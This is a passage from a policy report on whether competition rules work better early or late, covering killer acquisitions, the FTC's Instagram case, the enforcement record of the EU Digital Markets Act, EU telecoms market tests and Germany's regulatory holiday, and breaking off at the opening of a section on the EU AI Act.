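Reviews of the original decisions have run into the same difficulty. In *Merger Policy in Digital Markets*, Elena Argentesi and colleagues (2021) counted almost 300 acquisitions by Amazon, Facebook and Google between 2008 and 2018, and examined the British Office of Fair Trading's decisions on Instagram and on Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze. They found gaps in its analysis of how Instagram might come to compete for advertising. But these gaps do not show that the decision was wrong, and the researchers could not observe how an independent Instagram would have developed.

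The best evidence that companies buy rivals to get rid of them comes from medicine, where public records show which drugs are in development and when work on them stops. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed about 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue if the new owner already had a drug that treated the same condition in the same way. The difference was greatest where the buyer had more to lose from a new drug, because it had few competitors or its patent had many years left. This pattern would be harder to explain if buyers were only trying to avoid paying for the same research twice.

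Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their data were of this kind. A ban on all such acquisitions would therefore block about 12 to 18 other deals for each one that killed a project. An authority could be much more selective by reviewing only deals involving overlapping products, provided it knew about them. Many of the suspicious deals fell just below the size at which firms must notify the government.

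These findings do not transfer easily to Instagram, which Facebook expanded instead of closing. The alleged harm there was the loss of an independent competitor, which would not appear in a record of abandoned projects. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch (2021) examined 175 acquisitions by the five largest American technology companies. The buyers discontinued most of the products under their original names, but Gautier and Lamesch identified only one possible killer acquisition. Buyers often seem to have wanted the engineers or the technology.

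An acquisition may also affect similar companies that remain independent. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, found that venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by over 40 per cent in the three years after Facebook or Google made a large software acquisition. They suggest that customers hesitate to adopt a new product when they expect a big platform to absorb it. But there were only a handful of such acquisitions, and large companies may tend to buy when enthusiasm for a field is at its peak. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022) studied 392 acquisitions by five large technology companies and found that venture funding rose, though the effect faded after a few quarters. Investors may well fund start-ups because they hope to sell them to Google. Because their results conflict so sharply, the funding studies can't show whether clearing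 Facebook's purchase of Instagram was a mistake.

### Forty-eight challenges to completed mergers

Authorities sometimes take action against mergers that have already been completed. Kwoka and Valletti, in *Confronting Consummated Mergers*, collected all 48 American enforcement actions of this kind between 2001 and 2023, or about two a year. Their model, like Ottaviani and Wickelgren's, implies that authorities should block more mergers in advance when late remedies are costly or ineffective.

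Remedies for a completed merger can be structural, such as selling part of the business, or behavioural, such as a promise to supply competitors. Only 2 of the 48 cases ended with structural remedies alone, and most combined the two kinds. Agencies relied on behavioural remedies alone more often when they had waited longer to act, which fits the idea that *k* rises with time.

In 44 per cent of the cases, the assets the company had to sell were no longer in the market two to four years later. Kwoka and Valletti could not tell whether the remaining sales had restored competition, so the success rate is at most 56 per cent. Assets were more likely to survive when the agency acted quickly, when the companies had notified the merger in advance, and when the buyer was an established outside company rather than a start-up or the original owner.

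It is less clear how much of this failure resulted from acting late. Some of the businesses might have closed without any merger, and agencies may pursue completed mergers only when the harm is unusually bad. By comparison, in a 2017 review the FTC judged more than 80 per cent of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 a success. Most of those orders came before the companies had combined. The higher success rate favours early action, but the FTC was assessing its own orders and used a different test.

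A British case shows how an authority can keep a completed merger reversible. Facebook bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, in May 2020. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority soon ordered it to run Giphy as a separate business during the investigation. In 2021 the authority told Facebook to sell Giphy, and after an appeal and a second decision, Meta, as Facebook was by then called, sold it to Shutterstock in 2023. The process took three years, and Meta received $53 million for a company it had bought for more than $300 million, but Giphy was still a working business when it was sold.

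### What the FTC lost by suing late

When regulators challenge an acquisition late, evidence can be lost, the companies can be hard to separate, or the market can have disappeared. The FTC lost its case against Facebook for the last of these reasons. The market it described no longer existed by the time of the trial, and the judge read the law as requiring one that still existed. The difficulty of separating the companies did not decide the case, because the judge never reached the question of a remedy. The FTC still had good evidence of what Facebook intended in 2012, since the emails had survived. It had no evidence of how an independent Instagram would have developed, but it would not have had that in 2012 either.

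The FTC's lawsuit took up five of the thirteen years between the Instagram clearance and the ruling. If there was still a separate market in 2020, as Boasberg thought possible, the agency might have won a quick trial. Salop and colleagues warn that his rule therefore gives a monopolist a reason to drag out litigation. But the FTC caused some of the delay by taking about a year to produce a complaint the court would accept. If the appeals court adopts the states' proposal, slow litigation would no longer protect a company from liability, but it could still leave the court with no useful remedy to order.

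One argument for acting early is that wrongly blocking a deal is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. If Instagram had struggled alone, Facebook could have asked again to buy it a few years later. *Antitrust delayed is antitrust denied*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, argues that regulators should have blocked both deals at the start, but its reason is weaker. It claims that predicting the future is easier than reconstructing a past that never happened, which is doubtful because hardly anybody in 2012 foresaw a billion Instagram users or the rise of TikTok.

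The article also objects that TikTok's success does not show that the market was healthy, because its owner spent heavily on advertising to break in, including on Facebook and Instagram. High profits did eventually attract a new competitor, as Easterbrook predicted. But TikTok reached the United States six years after Facebook bought Instagram, and few start-ups could have afforded to enter the same way.

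The Giphy case suggests a middle course, in which an authority lets a doubtful deal go ahead but makes the buyer keep the two businesses separate until a fixed review date. That would keep *k* low while everyone learned more. It would also delay most of the benefits a merger is supposed to bring, such as the engineers and advertising systems that Facebook gave Instagram.

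## The EU's Digital Markets Act: advance rules for large platforms

The FTC lost its case against Meta because it could not prove a current monopoly, and the European Commission investigated Google Shopping for more than six years before reaching a decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) spares the Commission most of this work by imposing a list of duties on platforms above a certain size, whether or not anyone has shown that they did harm.

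The Act sets ex ante rules, but it came late for the markets it mainly covers. By 2022, Google had led internet search and Apple had controlled app sales on the iPhone for more than ten years. The Act is early only for newer products these companies add to their platforms, such as AI assistants.

### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

*Explaining Digital Markets Act* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the Act's thresholds. A company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also offer the same "core platform service", such as a search engine, browser, app store or social network, in at least three member states. That service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

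A company that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper for that service. The duties start six months later. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft, so their duties began on 7 March 2024. It designated Booking.com's owner in May 2024.

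The duties include:

- asking users before combining their personal data across services
- letting app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere
- letting people delete most pre-installed apps and choose another browser or search engine
- ranking other companies' services as fairly as the gatekeeper's own
- sharing search data with rival search engines on fair terms
- connecting messaging services such as WhatsApp to smaller ones that ask.

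The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for a repeated breach. Daily penalties can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For systematic breaches, the Commission can ban acquisitions or order the company to sell part of its business.

### The burden of proof

In an EU antitrust case about a dominant firm, the Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and show that the company's conduct could harm competition. The company can reply that the conduct benefits customers. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission counts users and compares the company's conduct with the duties the Act sets. The company, which the Act calls a gatekeeper, has to demonstrate that it complies, and the Act contains no general defence that a practice benefits customers. The Commission must still establish a breach before it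 can impose a fine.

A gatekeeper has some defences. It can ask the Commission to suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances beyond its control mean that complying would threaten its viability in the EU, or to exempt it on grounds of public health or public security. When it opens a phone to other app stores, it can take strictly necessary measures to protect the phone's security. It can also argue that a service, despite its size, is not an important gateway between businesses and customers.

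Companies had tried this last argument 15 times by April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). The Commission accepted seven outright, including those for Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards. It rejected three and investigated the other five, none of which led to a designation. The thresholds therefore flagged many services that the Commission did not consider gateways, but companies could correct these false positives before any duties applied. ByteDance's challenge over TikTok failed. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's approach to the burden of proof in July 2024, and ByteDance appealed.

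The thresholds can also miss an important service that has grown too quickly to have three years of figures. Some respondents to the Commission's 2026 review made this complaint about AI services. The Commission can designate a service that does not meet the thresholds after a market investigation, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system in 2024, and it began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. It can also impose a limited set of duties on a company that is likely to become entrenched, but by April 2026 it had never done so.

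### App-store steering

Before March 2024, Apple and Google did not let developers tell customers inside an app that they could pay less elsewhere. The Act's steering rule requires both companies to let developers promote such offers and sell to those customers without charging the developers for this. The companies can still charge developers a fee for initially introducing the customer.

Both companies started allowing links to outside websites, but they attached fees and conditions. Whether the right to link is worth anything to developers depends on the size of the fee. For example, if a subscription costs €10 in an app and the store keeps 30 per cent, the developer receives €7. The developer could charge €8 on its own website and keep nearly all of it, so both it and the customer would gain. But if the store takes 20 per cent of sales that follow a link, the developer keeps only €6.40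 and has no reason to send customers to its website.

The Commission opened investigations into both companies on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the duty began. It fined Apple €500 million in April 2025, and Apple appealed that July. A year after the fine, the Commission was still assessing Apple's revised terms. In July 2026 it fined Google €430 million over the same duty. The Commission found that Google's fees were too high and that it charged them for too long after introducing a customer (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had changed its terms by the time of the fine, which the Commission considered good progress.

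In its account of steering, the European Commission gives no figures for how many purchases moved out of the app stores or whether subscriptions became cheaper. There is slightly better evidence on a related duty, which made Apple allow other companies' app stores on iPhones for the first time. The developer Epic Games reported that 65 per cent of people who started installing its store gave up partway. After Apple simplified the process in July 2025, that fell to 25 per cent. Epic has fought Apple in court for years, and its figures don't show how many people went on to use the store, but they do suggest that Apple's installation steps had discouraged many people. Apple made the change three months after the Commission sent it preliminary findings of a breach.

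### Choosing a browser or search engine

The rule on default settings requires gatekeepers to show users a list of alternative browsers or search engines. Apple and Google introduced randomly ordered lists in March 2024. The Commission opened an investigation that month because it thought the design of Apple's list might discourage users from choosing freely. Apple changed the design, made more of its own apps removable and put the default settings in one place. The Commission closed the case in April 2025 without a fine.

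The main figures on the Act's results come from browser makers. Aloha reported a 250 per cent increase in new users and Opera a 164 per cent increase in new users on iPhones, while Firefox said its daily iPhone users had doubled in Germany and France. Counting only new users can make a small change look large. If a browser has 100,000 users and usually gains 2,000 a month, a 250 per cent increase means it gains 7,000, which makes it only about 5 per cent larger after a month than it would have been. Firefox's figure is more informative because it counts all daily users, but Firefox may have had few iPhone users to begin with.

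These figures don't show how much Safari or Chrome lost. Google's earlier choice screen, from the Android antitrust case, had only a modest effect on market shares, so a large shift this time would be surprising.

The Commission has better data on consent screens because it tracked how people responded. For some gatekeepers, more than 45 per cent of users refused to let the company combine their data, and in some situations up to 90 per cent did. This shows that many people use a choice when they get one, though the design of the screen affects what they choose. Meta had let Facebook and Instagram users choose only between agreeing and paying for a subscription without advertisements. The Commission fined it €200 million for this in April 2025. Meta appealed, but in January 2026 it added a free option that uses less personal data.

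### Hotels, shops and comparison sites

To comply with the ban on favouring its own services, Google removed some links to its maps, shopping and flight services from its search results and gave comparison sites more space. Hotels, airlines and shops then complained that their own websites had become harder to find. Their trade associations told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40 to 50 per cent of their unpaid search traffic, and that small hospitality businesses had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their web traffic or direct sales.

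These losses are plausible because space at the top of a results page is limited. If Google gives a prominent box to comparison sites, a hotel's own website moves down, and the hotel may have to pay commission on a booking it would once have received directly. Some of the sites that benefit, such as Booking.com, are also owned by gatekeepers.

But the figures come from groups that want Google to change the page again, and the European Commission reports them without a comparison group. Part of the decline may also have nothing to do with the Act. In March 2025, Google introduced AI Overviews in the EU, which answer questions at the top of the page and so give people less reason to visit any website. The Commission gives no figure for the traffic comparison sites gained, and those sites complain that Google is still delaying proper compliance.

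Google told the Commission in March 2025 that it had made no further changes since the duty began, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). The Commission fined it €460 million in July 2026. In PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026), Google argues that it will have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from European results, which would be a loss to people who use them. However, the Commission requires equal treatment, which Google could in principle also achieve by giving other companies' services the same prominence. Google was already testing new designs when the Commission announced the fine.

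### Features that Europeans got late

In June 2024 Apple announced that, because of the Act, it would hold back several features in the EU, including its AI tools, Apple Intelligence. The AI tools reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Part of that delay would probably have happened without the Act, since Apple first released the tools only in American English. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes how a later delay to Apple's AI version of Siri turned the Act into an issue for ordinary consumers.

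Although the FCC had stopped telephone companies from selling voice mail, Apple needed no permission under the Act to release these features. But the Act can require Apple to give competitors access to the phone functions its own product uses, which takes engineering work and may remove an advantage over rivals. A company that wants the law repealed also has a reason to make the law's drawbacks visible. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these reasons contributed to a delay.

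Whatever the motive for a delay, European customers go without the feature while they wait, and that loss is one of the Act's drawbacks. As with voice mail and answering machines, the size of the loss depends on how much better the feature is than what people already have. European iPhone owners, for example, could install ChatGPT or another assistant while they waited for Apple's.

### BEUC and CCIA

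BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance*, one of two opposing assessments published on 17 November 2026, concludes that six of the gatekeepers probably still break the rules far too often. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents national consumer groups, campaigns for strong enforcement and receives part of its funding from the EU. It complains of screens that push people away from rival products, and of companies that stall on the duties that matter most to their business, such as Apple's duty to let app developers steer customers to offers outside its App Store and Meta's duties on the use of personal data. The report's evidence consists of potential breaches that BEUC itself had reported to the Commission, and the Commission or a court may not agree that all of them broke the rules.

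CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, paid for the other study, which Jones (2026) summarises for CCIA in *Study Finds EU Digital Markets Act Has Failed to Deliver Promised Benefits*. According to the study, the Act has imposed high compliance costs and delayed new services, while Europeans have noticed little improvement in prices, privacy or quality. The study also examines ten other jurisdictions and finds that most declined to adopt equally broad rules. This is weak evidence about the Act's effects in Europe, because governments may have had other reasons for declining, including pressure from the companies or from the United States.

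The two accounts could both be right. If companies comply only on paper, customers will see extra screens and few benefits, which is roughly what CCIA's study reports. But BEUC wants stricter enforcement, while CCIA recommends acting only against demonstrated harm. Epic's installation figures support BEUC on one point, since more people completed the process after Apple improved it. But nobody has shown that better compliance leads to lower prices or better products.

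The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) calls the Act "fit for purpose" and proposes no amendments. The Commission proposed the law and enforces it, so it has an interest in a favourable review. The review has drawn criticism from opposite directions. *The EU's marking of its own Digital Markets Act homework found wanting*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, objects to the Commission assessing its own law. *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, blames lenient enforcement and political interference.

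### Was it faster?

Some conduct changed on the day the duties began, when choice screens and outside links appeared. Changes that satisfied the Commission, or at least answered its main objection, took much longer:

| Duty | Commission's action | Change in conduct | Months after March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: browser choice | Closed the case without a fine, April 2025 | Redesigned choice screen | 13 at most |
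| Apple: access for other firms' watches and headphones | Set detailed measures, March 2025 | First features by December 2025 | 21 |
| Meta: consent to combining data | €200 million fine, April 2025 | Free option using less data, January 2026 | 22 |
| Apple: steering | €500 million fine, April 2025 | New terms still under assessment in April 2026 | More than 25 |
| Google: ranking of its own services | €460 million fine, July 2026 | Deadline in September 2026 | 30 |
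| Google: sharing search data | Set detailed measures, July 2026 | Due in January 2027 | 34 |
| Google: access to Android for AI assistants | Set detailed measures, July 2026 | Due in July 2027 | 40 |

Google's ranking case shows the gain in speed most clearly. The investigation took two years and four months, compared with six years and seven months for Google Shopping, and it covered flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games as well as shopping. But Tech Policy Press' *The high stakes behind the EU's 890M Google DMA fine* points out that the ban on self-preferencing came from the Google Shopping case, so the faster procedure depended on what the slower one had established. The Act also took three years and three months to go from proposal to binding duties, though that delay occurred only once for all the services it covers.

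The Commission argues in its review of the Digital Markets Act that achieving the same results through competition law would have taken much longer and cost more, if it had been possible at all. That seems right for the Act's broad list of duties, although the Commission gives no estimate of the difference. Competition law can be quicker for a single urgent dispute. The Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' access to WhatsApp six months after opening a competition investigation, whereas every fine under the Act has taken at least a year.

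These disputes still went to court despite the advance rules. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta and adopted two decisions setting out how Apple must make its products work with those of other companies. The companies challenged all four decisions. Google said in July 2026 that it was considering an appeal against its fines. Private claims have also begun. For example, the French travel site Liligo sued Google in Paris in October 2025. But an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, and both Apple and Meta changed their conduct while their appeals were pending.

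The table fits BEUC's complaint about duties that threaten a company's income. Apple redesigned a choice screen within about a year, but after two years it was still revising its steering terms, which affect its commission. The fines may be too small to deter delay. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) puts Google's two fines at about $1.02 billion, less than 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Google may have earned more than that by delaying, though no public figures show how much.

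### What is still too early to judge

Google's duty to share search data produced almost nothing in its first two years. Rival search engines were interested in the data, but there was no meaningful uptake of Google's first offer. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes better terms, including a price formula and access for AI chatbots that search the web, but nobody can measure their effect before 2027. Messaging interoperability is also at an early stage. Two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, and Meta does not have to connect voice and video calls until September 2027.

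Effects on prices, investment and new competitors will take even longer to appear, and some may never become visible. The Commission says it has evidence that gatekeepers dropped plans for harmful practices because it was watching them, but it has not published enough for anyone else to check this claim.

Apple introduced many of its changes only in the EU, so researchers may be able to measure their effect by comparing browser shares on iPhones there with those in Switzerland or another nearby country, before and after March 2024. This would work less well for Google's search results, because AI Overviews reached different countries at different times. The Commission's next review of the Act is due in 2029.

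## When early rules were costly and when delay was

Early rules were costly in some of the seven cases, and late action was costly in others. In the Bell and broadband cases, the same policy was late for one market and early for another. The table gives the costs and benefits of what the authorities did, which was to rely on competition law in New Zealand and to let the sale go ahead in the Instagram case.

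| Case | Intervention | Timing | Measured cost | Measured benefit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mail and mobile phones (US) | Permission or licence before sale | Early | About $1.3 billion a year for voice mail, about $100 billion in all for mobile phones | None measured | Good on the existence of a loss, poor on its size |
| Bell System (US) | Limits on one firm, then a breakup | Late for telephones, early for computing | About 107 fewer patents a year from Bell's successors | 17 per cent more citations of Bell patents after the 1956 decree, 19 per cent more patenting after the breakup settlement | Good on patents, poor on prices |
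| New Zealand telephones | Competition law without a regulator | Late | More than four years without a local interconnection agreement, with no estimate in money | Household prices fell by 35 per cent, against 17 per cent across the OECD | Weak, because it is one country without a close match |
| Broadband and network sharing (US and EU) | Duty to rent lines to competitors | Late for copper, early for fibre | Less new fibre from incumbents, by a very uncertain amount | About $10 a year per New York household, faster connections in Britain | Fair on customers' gains, weak on investment |
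| Microsoft, Google and roaming | Individual cases, then a price cap for roaming | Late | At most about €300 for a traveller making an hour of calls a year | None in money, though courts corrected some mistakes | Good on dates and roaming prices, poor on lost competition |
| Instagram and WhatsApp | Merger review, then a lawsuit | Early review, late lawsuit | None measured | None measured | Very weak |
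| Digital Markets Act (EU) | List of duties for large platforms | Late for search and app stores, early for AI assistants | Apple's AI tools about five months late, partly for other reasons | More control over browsers and personal data, with no known effect on prices | Too early to judge |

Prior approval has the largest figures, partly because economists can estimate the loss from a delayed product once people start buying it. The Instagram row has no figure because nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become, but the loss may still have been large. The smaller figures also add up. If all of the roughly 105 million households in America had gained the $10 a year that New Yorkers gained from network sharing, the total would have been about $1 billion a year, close to Hausman's central estimate for voice mail.

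### Conditions that made delay costly

A slow case does the most damage when the market locks in before the case ends. Netscape agreed to sell itself 27 months after its lawyers complained about Microsoft, and the remedy took effect four years after that. But a long delay does not always lead to lock-in. The American government took 35 years to separate Western Electric from the Bell companies, and Western Electric then lost much of the Bell companies' business within a few years. Buyers of telephone equipment were probably worse off throughout those 35 years, but the market could still recover.

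Delay also hurts entrants that need the incumbent's cooperation, though only if the incumbent has a reason to refuse. Telecom readily agreed terms with Clear for long-distance calls but not for local ones. Sometimes there is no refusal; Haigh and colleagues, for example, know of no finding that telephone companies deliberately stopped customers from keeping their numbers.

Some harm remains even after the authority wins a challenge to a completed merger. In 44 per cent of the American challenges, the assets the company had to sell did not last. Giphy survived because British officials had kept it separate from Meta. How hard a merger is to undo depends partly on what officials do in the first few weeks.

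When regulators wait, they may lose evidence or gain it. By the time the FTC's case against Meta reached trial, Facebook and Instagram had the same owner, so nobody could observe how they would have competed. In the Google Shopping case, by contrast, the rival sites were still separate companies, and their falling traffic was evidence.

Delay was costly in New Zealand partly because the courts could reject Telecom's price but could not set another one. But authorities that have the power to act can still delay. In 2013 the FTC closed its inquiry into Google, although it had the power to sue and its own staff had given it a warning. Haigh and colleagues think companies can often outlast the authorities, because political priorities change and officials leave for private jobs.

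Bougette and colleagues favour early rules where officials are well informed and the bureaucracy works well, and later enforcement where neither is true. One reason they give for later enforcement is that private parties can sue when officials do nothing. In December 2023, the company behind a proposed European football Super League won a ruling against football's governing bodies in a case that no competition authority had brought. But Clear also sued, and still had no contract when the case ended.

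### Conditions that made early rules costly

Prior approval was most costly when the regulator had no deadline, as with voice mail. EU merger control also requires prior approval but moves much faster. According to De Streel (2007), in *Antitrust and Sector-Specific Regulation in the European Union*, the Commission has 25 or 35 working days for a first review and, if it has serious doubts, 95 or 105 more. The two reviews together take less than seven months, although companies often spend months in talks before formally notifying a deal. A deadline reduces delay but increases the risk that officials run out of time and approve something harmful, and that risk outweighs the benefit of a faster decision if nobody can undo the harm.

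Regulated prices can discourage investment when they apply to something not yet built. Hausman, in *The Effect of Sunk Costs in Telecommunications Regulation*, objects that the rents the FCC set for competitors spread the cost of a line over its working life and added nothing for the risk that the owner would not recover the investment. Suppose a line costs 100, lasts ten years and rents for 10 a year. If a better technology arrives after four years, the competitor can stop renting, and the owner has recovered only 40. The evidence on European fibre fits this argument. The argument applies much less to the rents for old copper wires or the cap on roaming charges, because those networks already existed.

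Rules tied to one technology can apply to products that regulators never considered. The FCC's distinction between carrying a signal and processing it covered voice mail, and Haigh and colleagues trace the American dispute over net neutrality to the same distinction. The Carterfone decision, by contrast, concerned a single device but created a general right that later extended to modems. Number portability also worked for both mobile phones and fixed lines.

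A rule with no review date can outlast the market it was written for. Restrictions that began with AT&T's 1956 decree lasted forty years. By the time Hausman and Sidak discussed the move from regulated monopoly to competition in *Telecommunications Regulation*, more than 80 per cent of people in most industrialised countries already had mobile service, and American cable companies were selling telephone calls. Regulators do sometimes drop a rule without waiting for a deadline. The FCC dropped its separate-subsidiary requirement for voice mail after six years, but a court order still kept the product off the market, so a review has to cover every restriction on the product. But companies cannot plan around rules that change every few years, as the American net neutrality rules did.

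### The EU's three-criteria test

European telecoms law turns several of these conditions into a legal test. Under *Article 67 Market analysis procedure*, part of the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, a national regulator can use the Code's market-power rules only where all three of these criteria hold:

- High and lasting barriers keep new companies out.
- The market is not moving towards effective competition within the period under review.
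- Competition law alone cannot deal with the problem adequately.

The regulator must then identify a company with significant market power, which roughly means a dominant position. It does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. De Streel explains that a company's conduct triggers an ordinary antitrust case, while the characteristics of a market trigger telecoms regulation.

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2020/2245* (2020) explains each criterion. A barrier may be economic, such as a network that would cost too much to duplicate, or legal. A legal barrier likely to disappear within five years normally does not count. For the second criterion, regulators must consider competitors already behind the barrier and lasting commercial agreements that give others access. They can treat a market as moving towards competition even if it will not become competitive until after the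 review period, provided there is already clear evidence of progress. Competition law is likely to be insufficient where authorities would have to intervene often or quickly.

The criteria give sensible results for New Zealand in the 1990s. Local calls would probably have met all three, because Clear could not duplicate Telecom's local network and the courts could not set a price. Long-distance calls would probably have failed, because Clear could use the railway's cable and won about a fifth of the market within five years. However, a regulator assessing long-distance calls in 1991 would have had to forecast Clear's success.

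The Code also requires regulators to repeat their analysis, normally within five years, and to withdraw the duties if a market no longer meets the test. Companies that depend on those duties get a notice period. The Commission listed 18 markets for possible regulation in 2003 and two in 2020. It removed two of the original markets in 2014, as EUbusiness' *Telecoms* (2014) reports. One of the two that remain is access to the local network, because the final connection to a customer is the hardest part to copy. The shorter list shows that regulators can let early rules lapse, but the rules may not have created the competition, since mobile and cable networks were spreading anyway.

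This system requires much more analysis than the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission mostly checks user numbers and turnover. It probably leads to fewer unnecessary duties, but regulators take longer to impose the ones that are needed.

### Germany's "regulatory holiday"

The three-criteria test is hard to apply to a new market because nobody knows how many customers or competitors there will be. The Commission advises regulators to avoid imposing inappropriate duties on such markets while preventing the leading company from shutting others out. It adds that upgrading an existing network rarely creates a new market.

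Germany went further in February 2007, when it exempted new markets from advance regulation unless the facts suggested that sustainable competition would otherwise suffer in the long term. Deutsche Telekom was building an expensive fibre network for VDSL, a faster form of DSL, and had asked for protection from rules that would open the network to competitors. Critics called the exemption a "regulatory holiday", or "Lex Telekom", and some suspected the German state of protecting a company in which it was the main shareholder. The Commission began proceedings eight days after the exemption and took Germany to court that September.

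The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany in December 2009 (Case C-424/07). It found that EU law called for caution in regulating new markets but did not exempt them. It also held that the national regulator had to examine each market and decide whether to regulate it, weighing several aims, including lower prices and more investment. The German parliament could not make that decision in advance or give investment priority over the other aims.

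The ruling settled who should decide, but not whether exemptions encourage investment. *EuGH*, a commentary by the German law professor Körber, agrees that parliament should not have ranked the regulator's aims but warns against regulating new markets too early. A large share of a young market is weak evidence of lasting power, because the market may still change a great deal. If competitors expect a right to use the new network, they may never build their own, so an early sharing rule can preserve a monopoly or even create one. Körber also doubts that the judgment made the German regulator more independent, since the regulator usually treated the Commission's non-binding list of markets as binding.

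Deutsche Telekom's behaviour weakens the case for the exemption. Körber notes that the company had been negotiating with competitors for months and had agreed to share parts of the network with some of them. He suggests that companies might invest without an exemption, and perhaps without much regulation either. But the companies were still arguing about prices, as Clear and Telecom had. The exemption stood for almost three years before the ruling, and nobody seems to have measured whether Deutsche Telekom built more because of it.

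Germany did get part of what it wanted from EU legislators. A reform that took effect sixteen days after the judgment required regulators to consider the investor's risk when they order a company to give access, according to The In-House Lawyer's *Commission victorious in ‘regulatory holiday’ action brought against Germany*. This addresses the investment problem more directly than an exemption does, because the regulator can let the investor charge more for access while still requiring it, although the regulator must still estimate the risk.

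In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Code with the Digital Networks Act. Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act* explains that the draft keeps the three-criteria test, although some had wanted to rely on competition law instead. Regulators could control prices only if milder duties, such as giving competitors access to ducts, would not solve the problem. Oxera, a consultancy that works for both regulators and telecoms companies, objects that the draft concentrates on high prices. It thinks the greater danger in some places is now that an incumbent will use loyalty discounts to keep customers away from a new network. The European Parliament was setting out its negotiating position in October 2026, according to heise online's *Digital Networks Act* (2026).

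### Weaknesses in the evidence

The nine conditions come from the same seven cases used to test them, so they were bound to fit fairly well. The EU test offers some independent support, because the Commission had adopted its criteria by 2003, before the disputes over Google Shopping and Instagram. But the people who wrote the EU test had also learned from telephone monopolies, so they drew on some of the same experience.

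The cases are also unusual, because people remember the products that succeeded and the companies that lost. Researchers have little to study when a feared harm never happens, whether or not a rule prevented it. All seven cases come from rich countries and from industries in which a few companies control access to customers. The losses were mostly higher prices, missing products and weaker competition, so the cases provide little evidence about physical danger or rare disasters.

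Companies on both sides funded some of the main studies. Deutsche Telekom supported the best-known estimate of how much access rules reduced investment in Europe, and Google's rivals commissioned the most detailed study of why its shopping remedy failed. These interests do not cancel out, because each sponsor paid for research on the kind of mistake that had cost it money and had no reason to measure the other kind. Watzinger and colleagues' study of the 1956 decree had public funding and one of the better comparison groups, but it measures only patents and citations.

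The evidence is strongest for open-ended prior approval and weakest for acquisitions, but no study of these cases compares early rules with later enforcement for the same technology at the same time. Roaming comes close, because the EU capped the price of calls two years before it capped the price of texts. However, the Commission had closed its competition cases by then, so this compares a rule with no action. New Zealand and Australia chose different policies in the same decade, but they also had different incumbents and courts.

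The three-criteria test may eventually allow better comparisons, because national regulators can keep duties in one part of a country and lift them in another. But regulators lift duties where competition is already strong, so a simple comparison would make deregulation look better than it was. Researchers would need to compare areas that only just met the test with areas that only just failed it.

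## AI oversight so far: European rules and American case-by-case action

The European Union passed a general law on AI in 2024, and most of its duties apply without proof of harm. The United States has no comparable federal law, and since June 2026 its government has dealt with the most capable models one company at a time. Both approaches are too new for anyone to have measured the burdens they have imposed or the harms they have prevented. This section therefore records events, because there is not yet retrospective evidence like that on telephone regulation.

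### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes others as *high-risk*. Some of these are stand-alone systems, such as programs that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Others are built into products, such as the AI that keeps a lift or a medical device safe. Before selling a high-risk system, providers must show that they have managed risks, checked their data, kept records and allowed for human supervision. Most providers of stand-alone systems can assess their own compliance, unlike AT&T, which had to wait for an official's permission to offer voice mail.

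Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties. They must document their models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Providers do not need approval before release, but the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to withdraw a model.

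| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
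| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

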